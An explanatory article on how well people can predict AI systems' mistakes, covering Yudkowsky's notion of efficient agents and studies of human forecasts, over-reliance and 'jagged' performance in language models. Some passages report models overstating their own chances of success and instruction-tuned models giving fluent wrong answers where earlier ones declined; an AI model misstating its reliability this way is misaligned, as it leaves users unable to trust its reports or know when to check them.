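# Whether humans can predict where current AI systems fail

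## What does it mean to predict an AI system's mistakes?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer questions, write software, draft documents and estimate quantities, and they get some of this work wrong. The study of how well people can anticipate those errors draws on computer science, psychology and forecasting research. Anyone who hands a task to an AI system has to decide how much to trust the result, usually before the right answer is available. People who know where the system fails can withhold those tasks or check the results more closely, instead of having to check everything or accept some errors without knowing where they are.

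Most of the systems in question are language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers tend to be as fluent as its right ones. It also usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next.

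Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A benchmark score is an average, so a user can estimate from a score of 90% how often the model will make errors on similar tasks, but not which tasks it will get wrong. Predicting success or failure on a particular task is called instance-level prediction, and it requires information beyond the average.

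Many systems can also attach a probability to an answer. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that claims it makes at 70% are true 70% of the time. Calibration is also a property of averages. If it rains on three days out of ten in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but someone who checks the sky each day can make better forecasts.

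### Foresight, recognition and having a better answer

Discussions of "predicting mistakes" tend to conflate three abilities. Foresight is saying, before a system produces any output, that it will fail on a given task. Recognition is seeing that an output is wrong. The third is having a better answer to replace it with.

People can have any one of the abilities to predict, recognize and correct an AI system's mistakes without having the others. Almost anyone can check a completed sudoku grid in a minute or two, even if they could not have solved the puzzle themselves or predicted from the empty grid whether a program would get it right. A user who knows that a model has seen very little Faroese text may expect it to translate badly into Faroese, but if they can't read the language, they can't find or correct the mistakes. A Faroese speaker could do both on reading the translation, but might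 not have expected the model to struggle.

These abilities also help with different decisions. Foresight helps a person decide whether to delegate a task, and recognition helps them decide whether to accept the output. A person who lacks recognition is at risk of over-reliance, which means accepting an output they should have rejected. An override, in which a person replaces the system's output with their own judgement, only helps if their own answer is better. Someone with poor foresight and good recognition can manage quite well on tasks that are easy to check, but they have to check all of them.

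### Efficiency

In the theory of advanced AI, a system is efficient relative to you if it never makes a mistake that you could predict. The main statement of this concept is in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, a now-defunct website for explanations of mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that do what people want). Arbital's index *By Likes* lists the article under Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment. The team behind the forum LessWrong later imported the site's content. Their *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates that content to about 2015–2017 and gives a good reason for wanting the concept, which is that it is more specific than the vague phrase "smarter than you".

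Yudkowsky's definition has two halves, one for beliefs and one for actions.

- An agent is *epistemically efficient* relative to an observer, within a domain, if the observer cannot predict the direction in which its estimates will be wrong.
- An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to an observer, within a domain, if the observer cannot think of a strategy that serves the agent's goals better than the one it picks.

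The key word in the first half is "direction". A directional error is one whose sign (too high or too low, yes instead of no) an observer can state before the answer is known. The observer may look at the estimate first. What counts is that they call the sign of the error before the truth comes out. For numerical estimates there is a compact way to write the condition. Let $a$ be the agent's estimate, $x$ the true value, and $I$ everything the observer knows, including $a$. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to that observer if

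$$E[x - a \mid I] = 0,$$

so that the errors average out to zero over any group of questions that the observer could have picked out beforehand.

Yudkowsky's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence (an AI far better than every human at every kind of thinking) might not know the exact figure. The Sun has something like $10^{57}$ hydrogen atoms, so an estimate that is off by one part in a thousand misses by about $10^{54}$. But people should not expect to predict that the superintelligence's estimate will be 10% too high, since it could use the same reasoning to correct the error. A weaker system might forget that a star turns part of its hydrogen into helium as it burns. An astronomer who noticed this could predict that the system's estimate would be too high without knowing the right number, which would make the system inefficient relative to the astronomer.

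Yudkowsky thinks the closest everyday comparison is the price of a heavily traded share. Such prices can turn out to be badly wrong, but nobody can reliably predict a 10% move over the next month. He suggests being at least as skeptical of someone who claims to out-guess an efficient agent as of a relative who boasts about beating the stock market.

The second half of the definition is relative to the agent's own goals. If a programmer builds a chess program to lose narrowly to children, its weak moves are not errors in this sense. This makes instrumental efficiency hard to assess in language models, because it is rarely clear what goals, if any, to attribute to them. The better strategy must also lie within the same domain, so unplugging the opponent's computer does not count as a better chess move.

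Suppose an observer can think of a strategy Y that seems to serve an instrumentally efficient agent's goals better than X. Then the agent won't do X unless Y has a flaw the observer missed or X is better than it looks. An agent that is not efficient might also do X by mistake. So when an AI system does something that looks foolish, an observer's view of its efficiency determines whether they should doubt the system or themselves.

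### Relative to whom, and at what?

Both kinds of efficiency depend on who is observing the agent. Arbital's companion page *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. The older engine could lose to a fairly strong amateur, and a human opponent could notice its quirks, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. An ordinary player can find no such habits in the 2015 engine without a computer's help. If it makes a move that looks weak, that player should conclude that the move is stronger than it looks. The engine is unbiased in the statistical sense, but only with respect to the biases this player can detect.

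The same engine might not be efficient relative to a grandmaster with hours to think. Efficiency can also vary by domain. A chess engine whose moves no amateur can fault is of no use for forecasting tomorrow's weather.

The definition also sets a high bar. According to Arbital, epistemic efficiency requires that the agent can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as the observer's, and instrumental efficiency requires that it search at least as wide a range of strategies as the observer does. Otherwise the truth or the best plan will sometimes be one that only the observer can find. An agent can also fall short because it lacks facts the observer has. A nurse who has seen the patient knows things that a program reading only the chart does not, and if those things bear on the diagnosis, the program is not efficient relative to the nurse, however well it reasons.

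Yudkowsky uses "efficient" without qualification only for an agent that meets both conditions relative to all of humanity in every domain. He thinks such an agent is almost surely superintelligent.

### Being wrong often and being predictably wrong

Efficiency concerns whether a system's errors are predictable and implies very little about how many it makes. A system that guesses fair coin tosses will be wrong half the time, but it is efficient relative to everybody. A system that gets 55 of 100 hard questions right is efficient relative to an observer who can't tell the 45 failures from the 55 successes.

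A system can also outperform an observer who can predict some of its mistakes. Say a system gets 90 of 100 yes/no questions right, and an observer working alone would get only 70. But suppose the observer can name 5 of the system's 10 errors in advance, perhaps because they fall in a subject the observer knows well. Flipping those 5 answers raises the score to 95, so the system is not epistemically efficient relative to that observer on these questions, even though its original score is 20 points higher than the observer's. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone who picked 5 of the 100 questions at random would pick only errors about once in 300,000 tries.

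The observer in this example raises no false alarms, which is generous. Each wrong answer that the observer flips adds a point and each right answer that they flip costs one. If the observer flips $k$ answers, of which $m$ were wrong, the new score is

$$90 + m - (k - m) = 90 + 2m - k.$$

Flipping therefore helps only if more than half of the flipped answers were wrong.

| Answers flipped | Wrong before the flip | Score afterwards |
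| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 95 |
| 10 | 5 | 90 |
| 20 | 5 | 80 |

The observer in the last row does have some foresight. One in four of the 20 suspect answers is wrong, against one in sixteen of the other 80. A reviewer who rechecked only the suspect answers would catch half the errors with a fifth of the work. Reversing the suspect answers, though, would add errors, because 15 of the 20 are correct.

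An observer may be able to predict the direction of errors in a system's probabilities even when they can't expect to improve any of its yes-or-no answers by reversing it. Suppose the system had attached 90% confidence to each of its 100 answers. With 90 of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated overall. The observer could still say that 90% is too high for the 20 suspect answers, where the right figure is 75%, and a little too low for the rest, where it is about 94%. Any claim that a system is efficient therefore has to specify which of its outputs the claim covers.

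Flipping works at all only because a yes/no question has exactly one other answer. Most work isn't like that. An observer may be quite sure that a language model will fail to write a correct proof of some theorem, or a working program for some unusual machine, and have no proof or program of their own to offer. "Not this one" isn't a strategy. The observer has foresight and lacks a better answer, so the model's efficiency on that task is untouched. A chess beginner is in the same position when a good engine plays a stronger one: the beginner can correctly bet that the good engine will lose, and can't suggest a single improvement to its play. (If the model also announces that its program works, that announcement is a yes/no claim, and an observer who knows better has found a directional error in the claim, though not in the program.)

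### Whether such agents exist, and whether it matters

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky wrote that instrumentally efficient agents were unknown "outside of very limited domains" such as tic-tac-toe, where perfect players exist. He thought chess programs were already far ahead of any human player but still not efficient relative to humanity as a whole, because a human who claimed to have found a better move than the program's might be right. This was an informal observation about the chess programs of roughly a decade ago. He ruled out corporations altogether, because outsiders can often name a company's mistake years before the company corrects it.

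A commenter on the article objected to the weight it placed on efficiency, arguing that efficiency is sufficient for many of the things people worry about in advanced AI but necessary for almost none of them. In the commenter's view, systems that are smarter than humans in some ways already raise the safety problem, and that problem doesn't change in kind when a system becomes smarter in every way. Economic value doesn't jump at that point either. If anything, assuming that an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier.

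The answer in the same thread concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. It defends the concept as something to expect from enough raw cognitive power, and as a short reply to people who predict that a very capable AI will make a mistake they can see themselves. It also claims that an AI that is efficient in no domain isn't relevant, since it couldn't even play superhuman chess. But the article describes chess programs as superhuman and not yet efficient, so the answer and the article agree only if "efficient at chess" means efficient relative to an ordinary player.

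Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes efficiency relative to human civilization as sufficient "(though not necessary)" for abilities such as using any tactic a human can think of. A commenter on that page adds that many of the safety problems in these writings are hard precisely for agents that are not yet epistemically efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour, and that control methods ought to work for systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The commenter seems to be right on the main point, and Arbital's own pages come close to the same view.

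The objection in the Arbital discussion allowed one exception, which is that being smarter than humans in every way is a real threshold for how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. If a system is epistemically efficient relative to a doctor, an engineer or a forecaster, that person can still improve one of its estimates by luck, but can't know beforehand which estimate to change or in which direction.

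## How well do people guess which questions a language model will get right?

Most people learn what a chatbot can do by asking it a few questions and extrapolating from the answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) built a survey to measure this extrapolation in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They use the term "human generalization function" for how a person who has seen a model answer one question revises their belief about how it will answer another.

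Respondents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, estimated how likely a large language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had responded to a different question and could revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the survey never named a particular model. The 16,347 questions came from two standard benchmarks and covered 79 tasks. MMLU supplied multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law. BIG-Bench Hard supplied the other 22 tasks, which are puzzles that researchers designed to be difficult for language models.

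In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most respondents gave the same estimate before and after learning whether the model had answered the other question correctly. Most people, for example, don't think a correct answer about a television sitcom says much about whether the model can do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues wanted more pairs that changed people's beliefs, so they ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would do so, and took most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. This produced 18,480 examples. They then collected at least eight responses on each of 492 further pairs for a test set, bringing the total to 18,972. Beliefs changed on 43% of the test pairs, but that figure reflects how the pairs were selected, since the researchers were aiming for half.

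People revise their beliefs predictably enough for a program to forecast when they will do it. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair of questions that changed beliefs gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A formula that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which had the text of both questions, reached 0.81. GPT-4 scored only 0.64. Vafa and colleagues suggest that larger models may have lost some of the relevant information, but they trained BERT on all 18,480 examples and showed GPT-4 only ten. Two versions of Meta's Llama-2, trained the same way as BERT, are a fairer comparison and scored 0.76 and 0.79.

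Wrong answers had more effect than right ones. BERT's predicted chance of a revision averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Some respondents gave explanations that sound like what people say about other people, such as "The LLM had a problem with an easy question" and "This question is just math, it should know".

People can revise their expectations of a model in predictable ways and still be wrong. Respondents who saw a model solve an economics problem about saving and consumption became more confident that it could do a short sum with small whole numbers. The largest Llama-2 model solved the economics problem but got the sum wrong. It also correctly tracked footballers' positions through a series of swaps, then failed on a problem with almost the same wording.

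People predict other people's performance better than a language model's. In a smaller test on high-school chemistry and logic puzzles, Vafa and colleagues told respondents that some answers came from people and some from AI systems, without saying which was which. Across 585 pairs of questions, respondents' confidence matched later performance much more clearly when the answerer was human than when it was a language model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for decision problems that have no correct answer. People predicted other people's choices much more accurately than those of a generative AI system.

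### Why a better model can be worse in use

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second matches it on arithmetic and can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who tries it on some arithmetic and some multivariable calculus will probably conclude that it can do all mathematics, and will give it single-variable problems. A user of the first model quickly finds out that it can only do arithmetic and never asks it for anything else.

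With 100 questions of each of the three kinds, the first model answers 100 and gets them all right. The second answers 300 and gets 200 right, so it gives 100 more correct answers but has an error rate in use of one in three. Whether the user is worse off with the second model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, the user is better off with the first, weaker model.

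In practice, people choose which questions to ask, and they choose differently for different models. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can reverse a benchmark ranking. It can happen with any two models where the first is right whenever the second is, the first makes at least one mistake, and the second gets at least one question right. If a user asks the first model only questions it gets wrong and the second only questions it gets right, the first scores zero in use and the second scores 100%. The proof doesn't establish whether real users choose questions in anything like this way.

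To find out, they scored eight models, using BERT's predictions to stand in for human beliefs and 500 sampled pairs of questions for each model. Let $b$ be the belief that the model will answer correctly, and let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for one question is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

which rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much worse a wrong answer is. A user for whom one error cancels $\alpha$ correct answers should hand over a question only if $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 99$ describes someone who wants to be 99% sure. They then divide by the highest possible total, which puts every score between 0 and 1.

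| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for users who needed 50% or 90% confidence. For users who needed 99%, it scored worst, and Alpaca, one of the smallest models, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them when the stakes are high.

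The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin, because the gap at 99% is 0.013 and depends on simulated beliefs. At $\alpha = 99$, wrong answers count for so much that the score is almost exactly users' average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. Read that way, simulated users thought GPT-4 was about 62% likely to succeed on the questions it failed, and Alpaca about 61%. The score doesn't depend on how many questions a model failed, and the larger models failed fewer. So the result shows that when GPT-4 failed, users had no more warning than when a weak model failed, and perhaps slightly less. It doesn't show that cautious users would encounter more errors with GPT-4 than with Alpaca.

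All eight models are now out of date, so the numbers in the table can't be carried over to current systems. The calculus argument still holds because it doesn't depend on any particular model.

### A forecasting game

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is an online game that lets anyone test how well they can predict GPT-4's performance. Players see 28 questions with their correct answers and estimate the probability that GPT-4 would get each one right. The site scores them by log-loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability they gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and a player who leaves every answer at 50% gets 0.69.

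Carlini's results page lists other players' average loss on each question. Leaving every prediction at 50% would give a loss of 0.69. The players' average loss was higher than that on 26 of the 28 questions, with the exceptions being the capital of France and a calculus exercise. The mean over all questions was about 1.40, twice the loss from leaving every prediction at 50%.

The players' poor average scores are good evidence that they were overconfident, but weaker evidence that they couldn't tell GPT-4's successes from its failures, because log-loss penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. The worst score on the page is 6.9, the loss for a player who gives the true outcome one chance in a thousand. If four players in five put 90% on the right outcome and the fifth put 0.1% on it, their average loss would be 1.47, although most of them leaned the right way.

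Carlini was also interested in questions that would surprise people, and he invited readers to submit others that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4". GPT-4's performance would probably have been easier to predict on a random sample of the questions people ask a chatbot. He warns on the site that the questions concern GPT-4 as it was at launch and that later models probably behave differently.

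### Judging an answer after reading it

People may find it easier to recognize a wrong answer than to foresee one, because they have more information. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this by having 301 participants read questions along with a model's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

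For comparison, the researchers calculated each model's confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it picked. For trivia, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true". They measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

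| Model | AUC of participants | AUC of the model's internal confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, even when they could see the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also thought the models were more accurate than they were. Part of this overestimate comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, and so included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM2 50%. Participants who were used to chatbots answering easier questions would naturally guess too high. Their difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way, because a wide mix of certain and uncertain answers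 should make the task easier.

An explanation could help people predict a model if it showed them how the model arrives at its answers. Steyvers and colleagues tested something easier, whether an explanation helps people judge the answer it accompanies. In a second experiment, they varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident, but the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". An explanation that doesn't help people judge the answer in front of them seems unlikely to help them predict the next one.

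Participants trusted answers less when the model's wording was hesitant. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to agree. People's estimates of whether the model was right became more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. These participants had little specialist knowledge. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

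People sometimes agree with a language model's wrong answers more often than its right ones. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the incorrect ones and 67.2% of the correct ones. They also spent less time on the incorrect ones. The researchers attribute the result to their choice of questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right. People's own guesses on such questions tend to be wrong, so a model that makes the same mistake will seem to confirm them.

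### Which way people misjudge

These results mostly suggest that people trust AI too much. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. They also expect an agent that is good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

More recent studies find that people overestimate how much time AI saves. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), one group of participants predicted how long short tasks would take with and without AI, and another group did them. The first group expected AI to save 68.5 seconds. It saved 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on the easy ones. People expected AI to save time on 18 of the tasks, but expected help from "another participant", described as highly intelligent, to save time on only 5. *The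 efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which uses 24 tasks that people can finish unaided in under five minutes, also finds that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple work. People could misjudge speed and still judge a model's accuracy well, but these results suggest that optimism about AI has continued beyond the models of 2023.

People can trust an AI too much, then too little after a single silly mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that both happen because people apply to AI a rule that works well for humans: someone who fails an easy task is probably not very able, and someone who succeeds at a hard one probably is. They tested this with 414 mathematics problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its successes had no relation to how hard the problems were for people.

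Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for humans, though their predictions fell with difficulty about half as steeply as their predictions for a randomly chosen person. They lowered their estimate of ChatGPT more after it failed a problem that was easy for humans than after it failed a hard one, and raised it more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one. Both adjustments were mistakes for ChatGPT 3.5 on these problems.

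The same rule leads people to treat an AI as good at everything or at nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants 60 tasks, one at a time, to assign to either a human or an AI, and showed them whether each choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both kinds of task, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on one kind and 23% on the other. Giving the first kind to humans and the second to the AI would succeed 72% of the time on average, against 66% for using the AI throughout. After all 60 rounds, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything. When the researchers described the system as a "black box" and removed its name and other human touches, 15% did. The two groups had only 59 and 58 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

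To test whether people can also trust a chatbot too little, the researchers used Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents either answers that misread the question in a way a person might or equally useless answers that no sensible person would give. In their invented example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy gets advice on where to install one (the humanlike mistake) or on brands of baby food (the strange one). Confidence in Dewey fell 80% more after the strange mistakes, and fewer parents asked for a link to it (39%, against 49% after the humanlike mistakes). Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the parents put off by these mistakes were missing out on good advice.

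### Experts who knew how predictable the answer was

The best human predictions in this literature come from scientists who were predicting the results of experiments, not the behavior of a model. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 tasks from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025. Each task is to predict the result of an experiment from its description. In one experiment, researchers gave puzzle boxes to two species of capuchin monkey, and the task is to predict which species will be more tolerant of company and better at solving the puzzles. *SciPredict* tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with web search switched off so that they couldn't look up the papers. A separate group of experts, about three quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own fields.

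The models got between 14% and 26% of the tasks right, and the experts about 20%. Both also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence on each task, its difficulty, and how feasible it was to work out the result without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on tasks they rated infeasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

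The researchers then sorted the models' answers by the expert scientists' ratings. The models did better on tasks the experts had called feasible than on those the experts had called difficult. So the experts' ratings predicted the models' success better than the models' own ratings did.

This result calls for some caution because the experts were judging the question, and anything that makes a question easier for everyone will produce the same pattern. Format is an obvious candidate, since models did much better on multiple-choice questions than on questions that asked for a number, and experts may well have rated the multiple-choice ones as more feasible. The 80% figure also applies to a minority of tasks, no more than about a fifth if experts got about 20% right overall and at least 5% in every group.

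The models often rated their confidence 4 or 5 on questions where they were right about a fifth of the time, so an observer who knew only their average accuracy could say in advance that the confidence was too high. The experts could also say which predictions deserved the least confidence. But they were right only 5% of the time on the tasks they called infeasible, so they usually had no better answer than the model's.

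Models also overestimate their abilities before attempting a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the overestimate has been shrinking in newer Claude models. Anybody can predict the direction of this error. The result can be consistent with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that a model's confidence was a much better guide than human judgement, because a model can be far too confident on average and still be more confident about the tasks it will get right. The studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues calculated theirs from the model's internal probabilities once it had an answer, while Barkan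 and colleagues and the SciPredict team used figures that the models wrote out on request.

### Expertise, the question, or the model

People saw the exact question in all of the experiments on correctness, so seeing it can't explain why some predictions were good and others bad. Seeing the answer as well didn't help Steyvers and colleagues' participants much.

Knowing the model seems to matter less than one might expect. The SciPredict experts rated questions without reference to any model, and their ratings still distinguished the questions models got right from those they got wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants had 60 rounds of feedback on one system, and a third of the first group still drew the wrong conclusion. But 60 rounds of school mathematics is little experience compared with using the same model at work every day for a year, and none of these studies tested people with that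 much experience.

Expertise is the explanation that best fits the evidence. The people who predicted badly were mostly members of the public, often judging questions they couldn't answer themselves, while those who predicted well were specialists in the subject. But the comparison doesn't isolate expertise, because everything else differed too. The SciPredict tasks were hard largely because they lacked the information needed to answer them. That is a problem for a chemist and a language model alike, so an expert's sense of difficulty carries over to the model in that case.

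There is less reason to expect subject expertise to help when the difficulty comes from how the model works. The questions with the highest losses in Carlini's game included finding the best move in tic-tac-toe and drawing the word "hello". Any adult can do both easily, but the players had no way to tell whether GPT-4 could too. None of these experiments asked specialists to forecast, question by question, how a named model would do in their own field, so it is still unknown how far their advantage extends beyond questions that are hard for everyone.

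## Why do systems that solve hard problems fail easy ones?

People deciding whether to trust an AI system with a task often start by considering how hard the task would be for a person. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well this predicts performance in 32 language models: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the BLOOM family, built by the BigScience scientific collaboration. The smallest had 350 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the strongest was GPT-4.

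The models answered five kinds of question, each with its own measure of difficulty.

| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of difficulty | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries | 3,142 |
| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | 1,570 |
| Locality | Name the largest city within some distance of another | How little known the city is | 2,341 |
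| Science | Answer school-level to graduate-level multiple-choice questions | Human ratings | About 1,500 |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit information, such as an agenda | Length of the text and amount of editing | 730 |

In the first of two human studies, the researchers asked people how hard the questions looked and used the replies to put all five measures on one scale from 0 to 100. A question's score is the percentage of people the participants would expect to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and naming the largest city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92. Most participants were not experts, so many questions score near the top of the scale.

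The researchers asked every model every question in 15 phrasings, which they took from or modelled on textbooks, exams and the web. A program sorted the 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. In an avoidant response, the model declines or fails to give an answer, for example by writing "I can't do that" or irrelevant text.

### Harder for people, harder for the models

The models were usually less accurate on questions that people expected to be harder, and the correlation was high everywhere except in the BLOOM models' addition. So a person who knows nothing about a model can still roughly predict where it will fail. Zhou and colleagues suggest using human expectations of difficulty when a model's own confidence is missing or unreliable.

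But the models also failed some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model errs more often on the items people expect to be hard. Zhou and colleagues measure it by how close a model comes to getting everything right below some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it. A model can be far from this pattern even if its errors correlate strongly with difficulty. For example, on a test with ten levels of difficulty, Model A might get everything right on levels 1 to 5 and everything wrong on levels 6 to 10, while Model B gets 90% right on level 1 and five points less on each level after that, ending at 45%.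 Model B has the better average (67.5% against 50%), and its accuracy falls in a straight line as difficulty rises. But a user can avoid Model A's errors by giving it only the easier half, whereas Model B makes errors on every level.

The real models looked more like Model B. Models further trained to follow instructions got more questions right than models that had only learned to predict text, but whether they got a question right was less closely related to how hard people find it. The largest instruction-trained models did no better on this measure than the smaller ones.

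### Wrong answers instead of no answers

A model without a clean cutoff could still be safe to use if it declined the questions it couldn't answer. Early models often failed to answer, but mostly by accident, replying with text unrelated to the question. Instruction-trained models gave more correct answers but also many more wrong ones, and in GPT-4 avoidance almost disappeared. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all* quotes José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, as telling *Nature*, "They are answering almost everything these days."

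Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the researchers also compared nine pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models. The two models in each pair had the same size and initial training, but only one had the extra training. The models with extra training avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but the share of wrong answers didn't fall, and among models without the extra training it rose considerably.

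Whether this makes the newer models "less reliable", in the title's words, depends on how one values avoidance. The researchers call a response prudent if it is either correct or avoidant, so a model that answered every question with gibberish would count as prudent despite being useless. Their case is stronger on the narrower point that users can recognize a raw model's gibberish as a failure, but need to know the subject to recognize GPT-4's errors.

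The models also didn't avoid questions much more often as the questions got harder, so users got little warning where they needed it most. Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused this by penalizing answers that sounded unsure and by adding more difficult material to the training text. One improvement they found was that instruction-trained models, when they did avoid a question, more often explained that they didn't know.

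Rewording a question changed the answers of instruction-trained models less than those of base models, but it still mattered in some cases. Some phrasings worked unusually well on hard questions but worse on easy ones, so a user who tested phrasings on a few hard questions could easily pick the wrong one for easy questions.

In the second human study, participants saw questions with a model's output and marked the output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Futurism gives their error rate as 10% to 40%. The only questions on which they rarely accepted wrong answers were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, both of which are simple to check. Participants recognized hard questions but didn't reject answers to them more often. Steyvers and colleagues' participants did about as badly with explanations to read. Three years after GPT-4's launch,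 Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the same trouble with plausible citations and mostly correct summaries.

The study left out models that use tools and reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Both omissions matter. For example, a model that can run a calculator doesn't need to add 50-digit numbers unaided. Zhou and colleagues later published examples from four newer systems, including o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence", then turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, o1-preview and a smaller version of it spent 50 to 140 seconds before giving wrong answers, when they could have declined. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples show that it persisted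 in reasoning models but provide little evidence of how common it was.

### What people mean by "jagged"

This pattern is usually called "jagged". O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the word to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and seven colleagues about a field experiment with management consultants. They described a "jagged technological frontier", with some tasks well within AI's abilities and others, seemingly just as difficult, outside them. In July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted that he had come up with "Jagged Intelligence" to describe models that solve complex mathematics but struggle with "very dumb problems". Mollick replied with a link to the paper, and Karpathy wondered whether he had seen it before.

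Dell'Acqua and colleagues used "jagged" to mean that a model can succeed at one task and fail another that looks equally hard. Karpathy used it to make a stronger claim, that a model can fail the easier of two tasks and solve the harder one. His examples in *Jagged Intelligence* include tic-tac-toe and counting the letter "r" in "barrier". Such reversals happen, but they are not the general pattern for language models. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models were still more likely to answer easier questions correctly.

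Later writers have focused on how unevenness affects users. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) argues, much as Vafa and colleagues do, that a model that is very good on average can be hard to use productively if people can't find out where it is reliable. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI.

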